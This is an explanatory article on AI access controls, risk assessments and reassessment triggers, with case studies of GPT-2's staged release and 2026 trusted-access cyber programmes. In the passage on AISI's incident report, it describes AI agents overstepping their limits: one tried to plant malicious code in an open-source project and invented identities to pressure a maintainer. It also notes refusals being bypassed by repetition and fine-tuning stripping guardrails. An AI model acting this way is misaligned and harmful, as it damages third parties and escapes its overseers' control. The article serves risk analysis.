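# Access controls and reassessment triggers for AI models and training data

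## Why a risk assessment depends on who has access

Access controls for an AI model are the rules and technical measures that determine who can use the model, through what interface and with which tools. Developers choose these controls partly based on a risk assessment, which is a study of the harm that the model's use could cause. Assessors have to make assumptions about the users and the setting, and those assumptions can become false even if the model doesn't change. For this reason, some developers and lawmakers now specify in advance the events, called reassessment triggers, that require a review of an earlier decision.

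### The model and what surrounds it

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer, a picture or a piece of code. Programmers write very little of its behaviour by hand. Instead, they run large amounts of text, images and other material (the training data) through a learning process that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve.

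Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without its developer. A developer that wants to keep control therefore tends to hold the weights on its own servers and give customers access through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another and gets answers back. A hospital's software can send questions to a model through an API without the hospital having the weights, and the developer can log those questions, refuse some of them or close the account. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls over the published copies. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, note that after such a release nobody can recall the model, its protections are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring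 its use.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it writes drafts in the firm's house style. The same process can change what the model can do and what it refuses to do. Some developers let customers fine-tune through an API, so a customer can change a model's behaviour without access to its weights.

Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm. Some are built into the model's weights, mainly as refusals learned in training. Others, such as filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and identity checks, operate outside the weights. This difference matters for access decisions because a developer can switch off an outside safeguard for one customer and leave it on for another without retraining the model.

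A model's affordances are the resources it can act with, such as tools, internet access, passwords and other credentials, and running time. A model that can only write text to a screen needs a person to carry out its suggestions, but a model with an email account and a payment card needs that person much less. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which deals with AI systems that escape human direction, argues that, other things equal, tighter limits on affordances and permissions are likely to reduce the risk and severity of such an event.

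Finally, elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. A poor prompt can make a strong model look weak, so testers may write better instructions, wrap the model in helper software (a "scaffold"), or use a version that rarely refuses. Their result is still only what they managed to get on that occasion, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

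### A claim with conditions attached

A risk assessment evaluates a model under particular conditions of use: the users, the interface, the affordances and the safeguards. A favourable assessment supports the claim that the risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, is acceptable under those conditions, including any that the assessors took for granted. It does not directly support the same claim under other conditions. If the conditions change, the claim may no longer hold, even if the model is unchanged.

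Suppose a company has built a model, Larch, that is good at chemistry and at writing software. A hundred testers, whom the company knows by name, use Larch on a chat page the company hosts. Larch is trained to refuse dangerous requests, a filter blocks most of those it fails to refuse, and it has no internet access. The assessors find the risk acceptable. The company then considers four changes.

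The first is to open the chat page to the public. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would try to get serious help with a weapon, and that refusals and the filter together stop 99 of every 100 attempts. Among a hundred people chosen at random, the expected number who try is 0.0001, and it should be lower for testers the company has vetted. Among 50 million members of the public, it is 50. If each of them tries once, the expected number of successes is 0.5. If each tries ten times and the attempts are independent, it is nearly five. The safeguards work as well as before, but they had only been shown to be good enough for a hundred known people.

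The second change is to let customers fine-tune Larch. The company's own copy of the weights stays the same, but each customer now gets an altered version. The assessors tested none of these versions, so their results apply only to Larch without fine-tuning. A version that a customer has trained on a few thousand examples of his own choosing may comply with requests that the original refused. Under OpenAI's framework, testers match their effort to the access that OpenAI expects to give. For example, they fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

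Third, the company could remove the filter for some users, perhaps chemists whose legitimate questions it keeps blocking. This may well be sensible, but the company can't then rely on the filter to prevent misuse by this group. It needs other reasons to expect no harm, namely that it has checked who these chemists are, that nobody else can get into their accounts, and that someone would notice misuse in time.

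The fourth change gives Larch internet access. Until now, the worst Larch could do was give a bad answer, which a person then had to act on. OpenAI's biological tests show why internet access affects the risk. They measure both how useful a model's information would be to someone making a weapon and how well the model works directly with tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. An assessor who looked only at Larch's answers has covered the first but not the second.

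The four changes affect different parts of the argument. OpenAI's framework lists claims a company might use to show that its safeguards are adequate, including that the people with access can be trusted, that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, and that the model lacks the channels through which to act. Once Larch is open to the public, the company can no longer claim that the people with access can be trusted. Fine-tuning casts doubt on whether the model still refuses reliably, the chemists' exemption makes the argument depend more on trust and monitoring, and internet access gives the model a channel through which to act. It is therefore worth recording which claims the decision relied on, as well as the verdict "acceptable".

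The conditions around a product change every week, but not every change calls for a new assessment. Some assessments cover more ground than the conditions required. If testers fine-tuned Larch, gave it good tools, removed its refusals and still found it incapable of serious harm, their finding extends, at least roughly, to a public Larch with fewer tools and its refusals intact. Evidence from permissive conditions applies to stricter ones much better than the reverse. OpenAI relies on something like this when it exempts from reassessment most fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model that it has already found to be below its "High" level of capability, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. Similarly, the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not require companies to repeat parts of an assessment that are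 still appropriate. Deciding which changes are large enough to matter is hard, and a decision made before the change is easier to trust than one a company makes when it already wants to launch.

The general idea is some years old. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) described reassessment as a continuing duty after release, and mentioned fine-tuning and wider access to outside tools among the updates a developer might make. The idea has since entered law, at least as background, in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which links the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models to their reach as well as their capabilities, and adds autonomy and access to tools as influences. Developers have also put it in their own documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions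 under which the justification may no longer hold".

Some of those conditions are outside the developer's control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the factors that Google DeepMind may weigh before a release. They include the scope of the deployment, improvements in capability after the assessment, the likelihood that someone will bypass or deactivate the safeguards, and whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. The last factor is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. Marginal risk can rise or fall even if Larch and its hundred testers stay the same.

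Checking whether a risk assessment still applies requires a written record of the conditions it assessed, and developers do not always publish these in usable detail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer. The reviewers could not tell from DeepMind's paper whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind had limited the argument to internal deployment (use inside the company) but did not fully describe which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. An outsider who later learned that another team had access, or that the model had been given long-term memory, could not have told whether the argument still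 applied.

### Access review, security review and risk assessment

People use "review" for at least three different activities. An access review covers who holds which permissions and whether they still need them. A security review covers whether someone could break into the system or whether a configuration mistake has left it open. A risk assessment covers what harm could follow, including harm from people who use the system exactly as the company permits.

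OpenAI's framework keeps access controls, security testing and risk assessment fairly distinct. The company lets only authorised staff access the parameters of unreleased models through an interface, and it regularly reviews those controls. It checks its security using methods including vulnerability scanning, outside audits and penetration testing, in which authorised experts simulate an attack. Separately, it estimates the probability and severity of harms such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons.

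An access review might find that Larch has 112 active accounts instead of the expected hundred because twelve contractors kept their access after leaving. A security review might find a badly configured server that lets anyone with the right link use Larch without the filter. Neither reviewer would need to ask what an authorized tester could do with Larch, but both findings affect the risk assessment, which was based on a hundred users who could reach Larch only through the filter. If the reviewers don't tell the assessors, the assessors will go on defending a claim about conditions that no longer exist.

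When the company opens Larch to the public, an access review and a security review could both find no problems, because there are no stale accounts or intruders and every user has exactly the permission the company intended. Those results don't show that the launch is acceptable, which is a matter for the risk assessment alone.

### Frameworks, thresholds, safety cases and the people who use them

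A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to train, use or release a model. Twelve companies had one in December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Developers do not always wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A threshold concerns ability, so knowing whether a model has crossed it does not settle who should have access to the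 model or under what conditions.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough in a given use. Engineers borrowed the form from older industries, and it fits AI imperfectly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that aircraft software is frozen after certification, whereas AI systems keep changing through fine-tuning, retraining and wider access to tools. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) says a safety case should specify the setting, such as whether release is staged or global and whether users get an API or the model itself, and include a procedure for revising the argument when the context changes.

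Several groups take part in the decision. A product team usually proposes the change because it wants the feature or the customers. Security staff judge whether the system is secure, and safety staff test the model and write the assessment. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the process. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

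Regulators mostly leave the daily choices about accounts, filters and tools to the company. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to a full assessment before they place one of the most capable models on the market. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* they report what they have done to the European AI Office, which therefore sees the company's own account of the risk. Much then depends on whether a product manager who is about to switch on fine-tuning realises that the safety staff need to know. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case, but it can do so only after someone has raised the case.

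## How wider access to a model changes its risk

Access to a model has at least five parts that can vary: the number and kind of users, the interface, the safeguards in force, the model's affordances, and the company's ability to withdraw access later. A company can widen access by adding users and changing nothing else, or by letting existing customers do more, such as fine-tune the model. These parts affect risk in different ways, and a single decision to "open up" a model often changes several of them.

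### The dimensions of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed AI releases on a scale with six levels. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, and outsiders may not know it exists. In a gradual or staged release, the developer widens access over time. Hosted access usually means people use the model through a web page. API access may include fine-tuning. A downloadable (or "open-weight") release includes the model's weights, and a fully open one adds the training data, code and documentation. The more open a system is, the easier it is for outsiders to study and audit, but the less control the developer has over what they do with it.

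These levels mostly describe the interface. Developers decide separately who can use it. For example, a company can offer an API to everyone or to three laboratories, and can require an application form for a download. Solaiman considers such a form unreliable for downloads, because approved users can pass the files on and the developer can't fully monitor whether they do.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a file of model weights as both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which they can run on the right computer. A developer can give people limited use of the tool through an interface while keeping the information private. Shevlane calls this structured access and divides its controls into two groups. Use controls govern who uses the model, for what purpose and with which functions. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering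 the model, or building their own version of it, to escape the use controls. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could leave medical text out of the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool. Turning customers away is easier to adjust later, but it doesn't stop someone who already has the weights.

People who are allowed to use a model may still be unable to use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) groups the practical obstacles under resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skill and eligibility) and utility (for instance, how well the model handles a user's language). In early 2025, it put the cost of the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, at $200,000 or more, even with the weights stored at reduced precision.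 A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger model, could run on a personal computer. Access to a published model can therefore keep widening after release as hardware gets cheaper and other people build compressed versions and simple chat pages, without any further decision by the developer that anyone could review.

A description such as "available through the API" also leaves out the safeguards and affordances. It applies to any API customer, whether or not there is a filter and whether or not the model has internet access.

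### Three claims about wider access

The usual argument for caution combines three claims:

1. More users include more people who intend harm.
2. Richer interfaces weaken safeguards.
3. A developer can't take back some forms of access.

If all three claims are true, a company that widens access should expect more harm and should want better evidence before taking a step it can't reverse. I don't think any of them is obvious without qualification, and the qualifications matter for access decisions.

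Solaiman and colleagues claim that as a system reaches more people, the number who can benefit rises and so does the number of potential malicious actors. This follows if a fixed share of people intend harm, but the share may change as access widens. People with a strong reason to misuse a model may be among the first to sign up, in which case the ten-millionth user adds less risk than the thousandth. On the other hand, a convenient chat page can attract people who would never have set up an API account. The share is also hard to measure, since anyone who intends harm has good reason to hide it.

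The clearest support for the claim about interfaces comes from fine-tuning. Solaiman and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, report that fine-tuning can override a model's guardrails even when the developer keeps the weights, and even when the customer means no harm. A law firm that trains a model on its own contracts could unknowingly weaken the model's refusals. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for open-weight models.

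A developer can still supervise how customers use a richer interface. Shevlane suggests that the developer could host the fine-tuning itself and vet each proposed change. It could inspect the customer's training examples, test the altered model and keep a filter running outside the weights. Hosted fine-tuning mainly threatens the safeguards inside the model, whereas a download also puts external safeguards beyond the developer's control. Researchers have tried to protect downloaded models, for example by encrypting the weights or by making a model's performance collapse if anyone alters them, but Shevlane calls control over software on other people's computers an uphill struggle.

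The risk added by removing a model's safeguards also depends on how well they worked in the first place. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, met few obstacles when it tried two open-weight models on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the task a few times. Fine-tuning would have removed little protection in this case. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the safeguards on closed models also fail, so a fair comparison is between an open release and the defences that an API has in practice.

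Nobody can recall published weights, and Shevlane notes that recipients can easily pass them on. In 2022, Stability AI hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for users and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer and the sites that distribute a model can at most stop new downloads.

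A mistake can do more harm if a company releases a model's weights than if it hosts the model. If serious misuse of a hosted model comes to light after a month, the company can close the accounts or withdraw the feature, which limits most of the damage to that month. After a release of weights, misuse can continue for as long as the copies remain useful. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes the work done before an open-weight release more important.

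Hosted access isn't fully reversible either. Closing an account doesn't erase the code or instructions its owner has saved. A user can also train a new model on the hosted model's answers, which is one reason for developers to limit the number of queries. Permanent access also has benefits. AISI points out that open weights give people a base that no provider can change or withdraw, and scientists need the same model to repeat an experiment.

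### An invented example

Some invented figures show how these changes interact. Let

expected harmful uses = users × share with harmful intent × chance that safeguards fail

and suppose that everyone with harmful intent tries once. A company offers a model to the public with full safeguards. It also runs a vetted programme with loose safeguards, which it later enlarges.

| Access | Users | Share with harmful intent | Chance that safeguards fail | Expected harmful uses |
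|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, full safeguards | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Vetted, loose safeguards | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Enlarged vetted group, weaker checks | 200,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.9 | 36 |

With 2,000 vetted users, the company can drop nearly all its safeguards and still expect far fewer harmful uses than it gets from the public, because the group is so small. The share of users with bad intent is set the same for both groups, so the estimate doesn't include any reduction from vetting.

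Then the group grows a hundredfold and the share doubles, so the expected number rises 200-fold, to 36. Growth alone would have raised it to 18. The share is now higher among vetted users than among the public, because people who want a model without filters have a reason to apply for this version, and weaker checks let more of them in. Even at the original share of 1 in 10,000, the vetted programme would overtake the public service at about 111,000 users. The company could pass that number through routine approvals of new accounts, without making a decision that felt like a launch.

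The share in every row is a guess. If every share is ten times too low, the totals change but their order stays the same. An error in the enlarged group's share alone could reverse the order. With a share of 1 in 50,000, for example, that group's total falls to 3.6.

The formula also gives every harmful use the same weight, whether it is one phishing email or an attack on a hospital. More careful estimates treat these cases separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes scenarios by attacker, target and method, including one for ransomware against small businesses and another for phishing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk in each scenario first without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement, and then with them. This approach captures severity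 better but requires many more estimates.

### From a harmful answer to actual harm

A person who gets past a filter still has to use the answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this step with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and 77 were also given language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used the models.

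Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance in the main analysis.

The trial had only nine completions in all. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a modest one. Participants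 with models also got further, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A trained biologist would be better able to catch the models' errors, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model would help one. It is also not direct evidence about later models or models connected to laboratory tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

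The trial shows why an access decision needs separate estimates of whether safeguards will fail and whether someone will be harmed. If a company had relied on the trial in 2025 to relax a filter for novices, the decision would have depended as much on the skill of those users and the ability of those models as on the filter.

### Harm that no user intended

A model can cause harm even when no user intends it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives bad health advice as an example of an accident likely to become more common as the number of users grows. If no users intend harm, the formula gives zero harmful uses, however many people get bad advice.

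Giving models more tools and access can also cause accidents when nobody intends an attack. In July 2026, AISI's staff were testing seven models on simulated computer networks. They had given the models internet access, partly so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous hacking). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents (models that work through many steps by themselves) took against real people and organizations in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

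AISI describes no comparison group, such as runs with the internet off or the filters on. This hardly matters for the internet, because an agent without a connection can't contact a stranger's project, but it matters a great deal for the filters, which might have stopped all 19 actions or very few. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs, so internet access and missing filters weren't enough by themselves to produce the behaviour.

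Ten in 122 is also not a reliable estimate of the rate in other settings. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" once he knew about the internet access and the missing filters. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson stresses that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. Both points are fair, but the testers were also users, and they had more permissive access than the public gets. Giving them much the same access became riskier as models became more capable. AISI had judged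 the internet connection an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

### What people gain from wider access

Wider access also helps defenders. A security team that gets a strong model can find and repair flaws in its own software, so a rule that keeps out one attacker along with a thousand defenders may leave everyone worse off. Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2024 that automated searches for software flaws might favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems. They assumed that defenders would keep getting the best tools and would invest in using them. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded. Such jumps make that assumption more important, because defenders have to move faster.

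Wider access also lets people check the developer's claims. With the weights, outside researchers can examine how a model works, run tests that a filter would block and repeat each other's experiments. Hospitals and banks can run the model on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. These benefits have limits. For instance, Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers also need the training data to trace a bias to its origin.

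Structured access can supply some of this scrutiny. Shevlane proposes that a developer could run outside researchers' tests on a private model and send back the results, or give approved researchers deeper access. The developer would still decide who may examine the model, which critics see as too much power for a company that sells the product. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that if everybody has a copy, each person is free to use the model but has no say over how others use it. The already powerful may gain most, since employees, for example, can't simply start using a surveillance system on their employer.

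This argument is a good reply to the idea that publishing weights automatically spreads power. It is less convincing as a defence of access rules that a company writes alone, because it depends on outside rules that may not exist yet. Kapoor and colleagues also see a benefit in letting more people decide what model behaviour is acceptable.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Refusing someone access to a model prevents very little harm if they could do the same damage with a search engine or a rival's model. This is why marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, matters. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it when a developer publishes a model's weights. The assessor identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, asks how easily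 people could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six didn't show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. In their own preliminary analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, as of early 2024. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could tune open models to depict a particular person and run them on ordinary devices.

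How much wider access to a model changes its risk depends heavily on which alternative the assessor compares it with. In AISI's July 2026 tests of cyber ability, two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it trailed by nearly seven months, but AISI considers this comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders.

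A narrower gap on these tests doesn't mean that open models have caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined a newer model whose developer planned to publish the weights that month. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models.

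Publishing a model about as capable as GLM-5.2, which is already open, adds little risk beyond that of GLM-5.2 itself. It may add a good deal compared with an equally capable closed model, because nobody can monitor the copies or close a user's account. If an open model of similar ability will arrive within months, restrictions on a closed model delay wider access, and the value of that delay depends on how well defenders use it.

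Critics object that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge open-weight releases against earlier ones. Suppose a company may release any model that raises risk by no more than 5% over what is already available. Twenty releases that each add the full 5% would all follow the rule, but together they would raise risk to about 2.65 times its original level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that risk can build up gradually this way. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a company can pass such a test by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that several companies can each add a little risk at the same time.

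Competition makes this worse. Williams and colleagues found at least six companies whose safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The reasoning is that if a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company's own stricter ones may no longer reduce the total risk by much. This holds only if the company judges the rival's model and safeguards correctly, often from incomplete public information, and if the risk doesn't grow with the number of people using weakly protected models. Williams and colleagues doubt that the second condition holds for accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how this reasoning could lead each company to act recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

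Marginal risk is still a useful measure despite these objections. Total risk is often harder to estimate, and a company that withholds a model gives up its benefits even if attackers lose nothing. But a moving baseline should not be the only test of what is acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI, for example with the technology of 2023, or with the most risk-enabling models already available. In the invented case, the risk after the twentieth release is 5% above the moving baseline and 165% above a baseline fixed at the first comparison.

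## Staged release and access for vetted users

A developer that can't predict how much risk wider access would add may release a model in stages and try to learn from each one before deciding on the next. Vetted access limits a model to users whose identity or purpose the developer has checked, often with looser safeguards than the public gets. It can be a stage before public release or continue indefinitely alongside the public service.

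### When a stage provides evidence

Each stage of a release specifies who gets access, what they may do, what the developer measures, and what result permits the next stage. The company that built Larch, the hypothetical chemistry model, might admit 500 vetted chemists for eight weeks with the filter off. Its staff would review a sample of their sessions. If they found no serious misuse and no accounts used by unauthorized people, the company would admit another 5,000 chemists. Anyone who has read these conditions can check whether the company followed them, even if they were badly chosen.

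Developers usually publish the first two parts, because customers need to know whether they qualify and what they will get. Without the other two, a stage may only delay release. A stage informs the next decision only if some result it could plausibly produce would change that decision. If the company would admit the 5,000 chemists on the same date whatever the first 500 did, the eight weeks provide no evidence for that decision. Good behaviour by vetted chemists would also provide little evidence on whether to give the public a model with no filter.

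A delay between release stages can still be useful. Solaiman describes it as time to reduce risk, for instance by monitoring malicious activity and studying possible harms. If a defender repairs a security flaw during the delay, the next group of users can't exploit it. This benefit depends on what people do in that time, so a company that relies on it should be able to show the repairs.

### GPT-2 in 2019

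OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts, so it held back the larger versions at first, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) recounts. It released a version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

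Anyone could download each version, so the stages differed in model size rather than in who had access. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's plan to use findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones. This involves some guesswork because a larger model may do things that a smaller one can't. OpenAI reduced the guesswork by letting four research institutions study the full model before its release. Cornell University studied whether readers believed its text, a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect its output.

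In August, OpenAI said it expected to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It didn't say how bad the findings would have to be.

In one early study, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious. By November, Cornell researchers had credibility scores out of 10 for three versions: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small increase of 0.19 between the last two as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI itself had published the 774-million version three months earlier. Compared with the 355-million version, published in May, the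 increase was 0.84.

The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but admitted that it couldn't know of every threat, and it had no logs of how people used downloaded copies of the model.

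It is hard to know whether any of this could have stopped the final release. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November, so withholding the last version would have achieved less and less. OpenAI also said it kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, which is a reason to finish regardless of the findings. OpenAI published the evidence that GPT-2's stages produced, including the parts that counted against release, but there was no rule connecting that evidence to the decision.

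### Trusted Access for Cyber and Mythos Preview

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic staged access differently for cybersecurity, with safeguards that depended on the user. A request often doesn't reveal whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The person may want to repair the code or break into a system that runs it.

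OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Individuals who verified their identity would get fewer refusals when doing security work, and research teams could ask to join an invitation-only programme with more permissive models. The rules still prohibited stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorization. OpenAI expected to adjust the programme as it learned from early participants, but didn't say what it would measure.

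On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It said similar models would need better safeguards before a general release, and that it would test these safeguards on a less dangerous model. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed.

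A week later, OpenAI extended its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced more tiers, the highest of which included GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this version to refuse less and to help with tasks such as binary reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code). According to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*, individuals verified their identity on a web page, while companies applied through their OpenAI representative. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

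Anthropic chose organisations whose software mattered to many other people, while OpenAI wanted objective criteria that anyone could try to meet. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's approach lets in defenders whom a company would not think to invite, but it relies more on identity checks, and a correct name and address is weak evidence of what someone intends to do.

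On May 7, OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works, but the safeguards still block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, is intended for authorised penetration testing.

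OpenAI illustrates the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber with a request to try an exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 declines, even for a verified defender, and offers a safer check. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack and tests it on a local copy. The request contains no proof that the user may attack the site, so protection depends on user checks and monitoring. From June 1, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. Organisations could instead attest that they already had such logins.

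OpenAI said that the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable, so a difference in misuse between the two would probably have come from the looser safeguards or from the users. The June update made the cause of any difference harder to identify. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that the new version was both more permissive and more capable, scoring 85.6% on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. At the same time, OpenAI started letting approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products for their customers. Until then, approved organisations had mostly worked on systems they owned or had permission to test.

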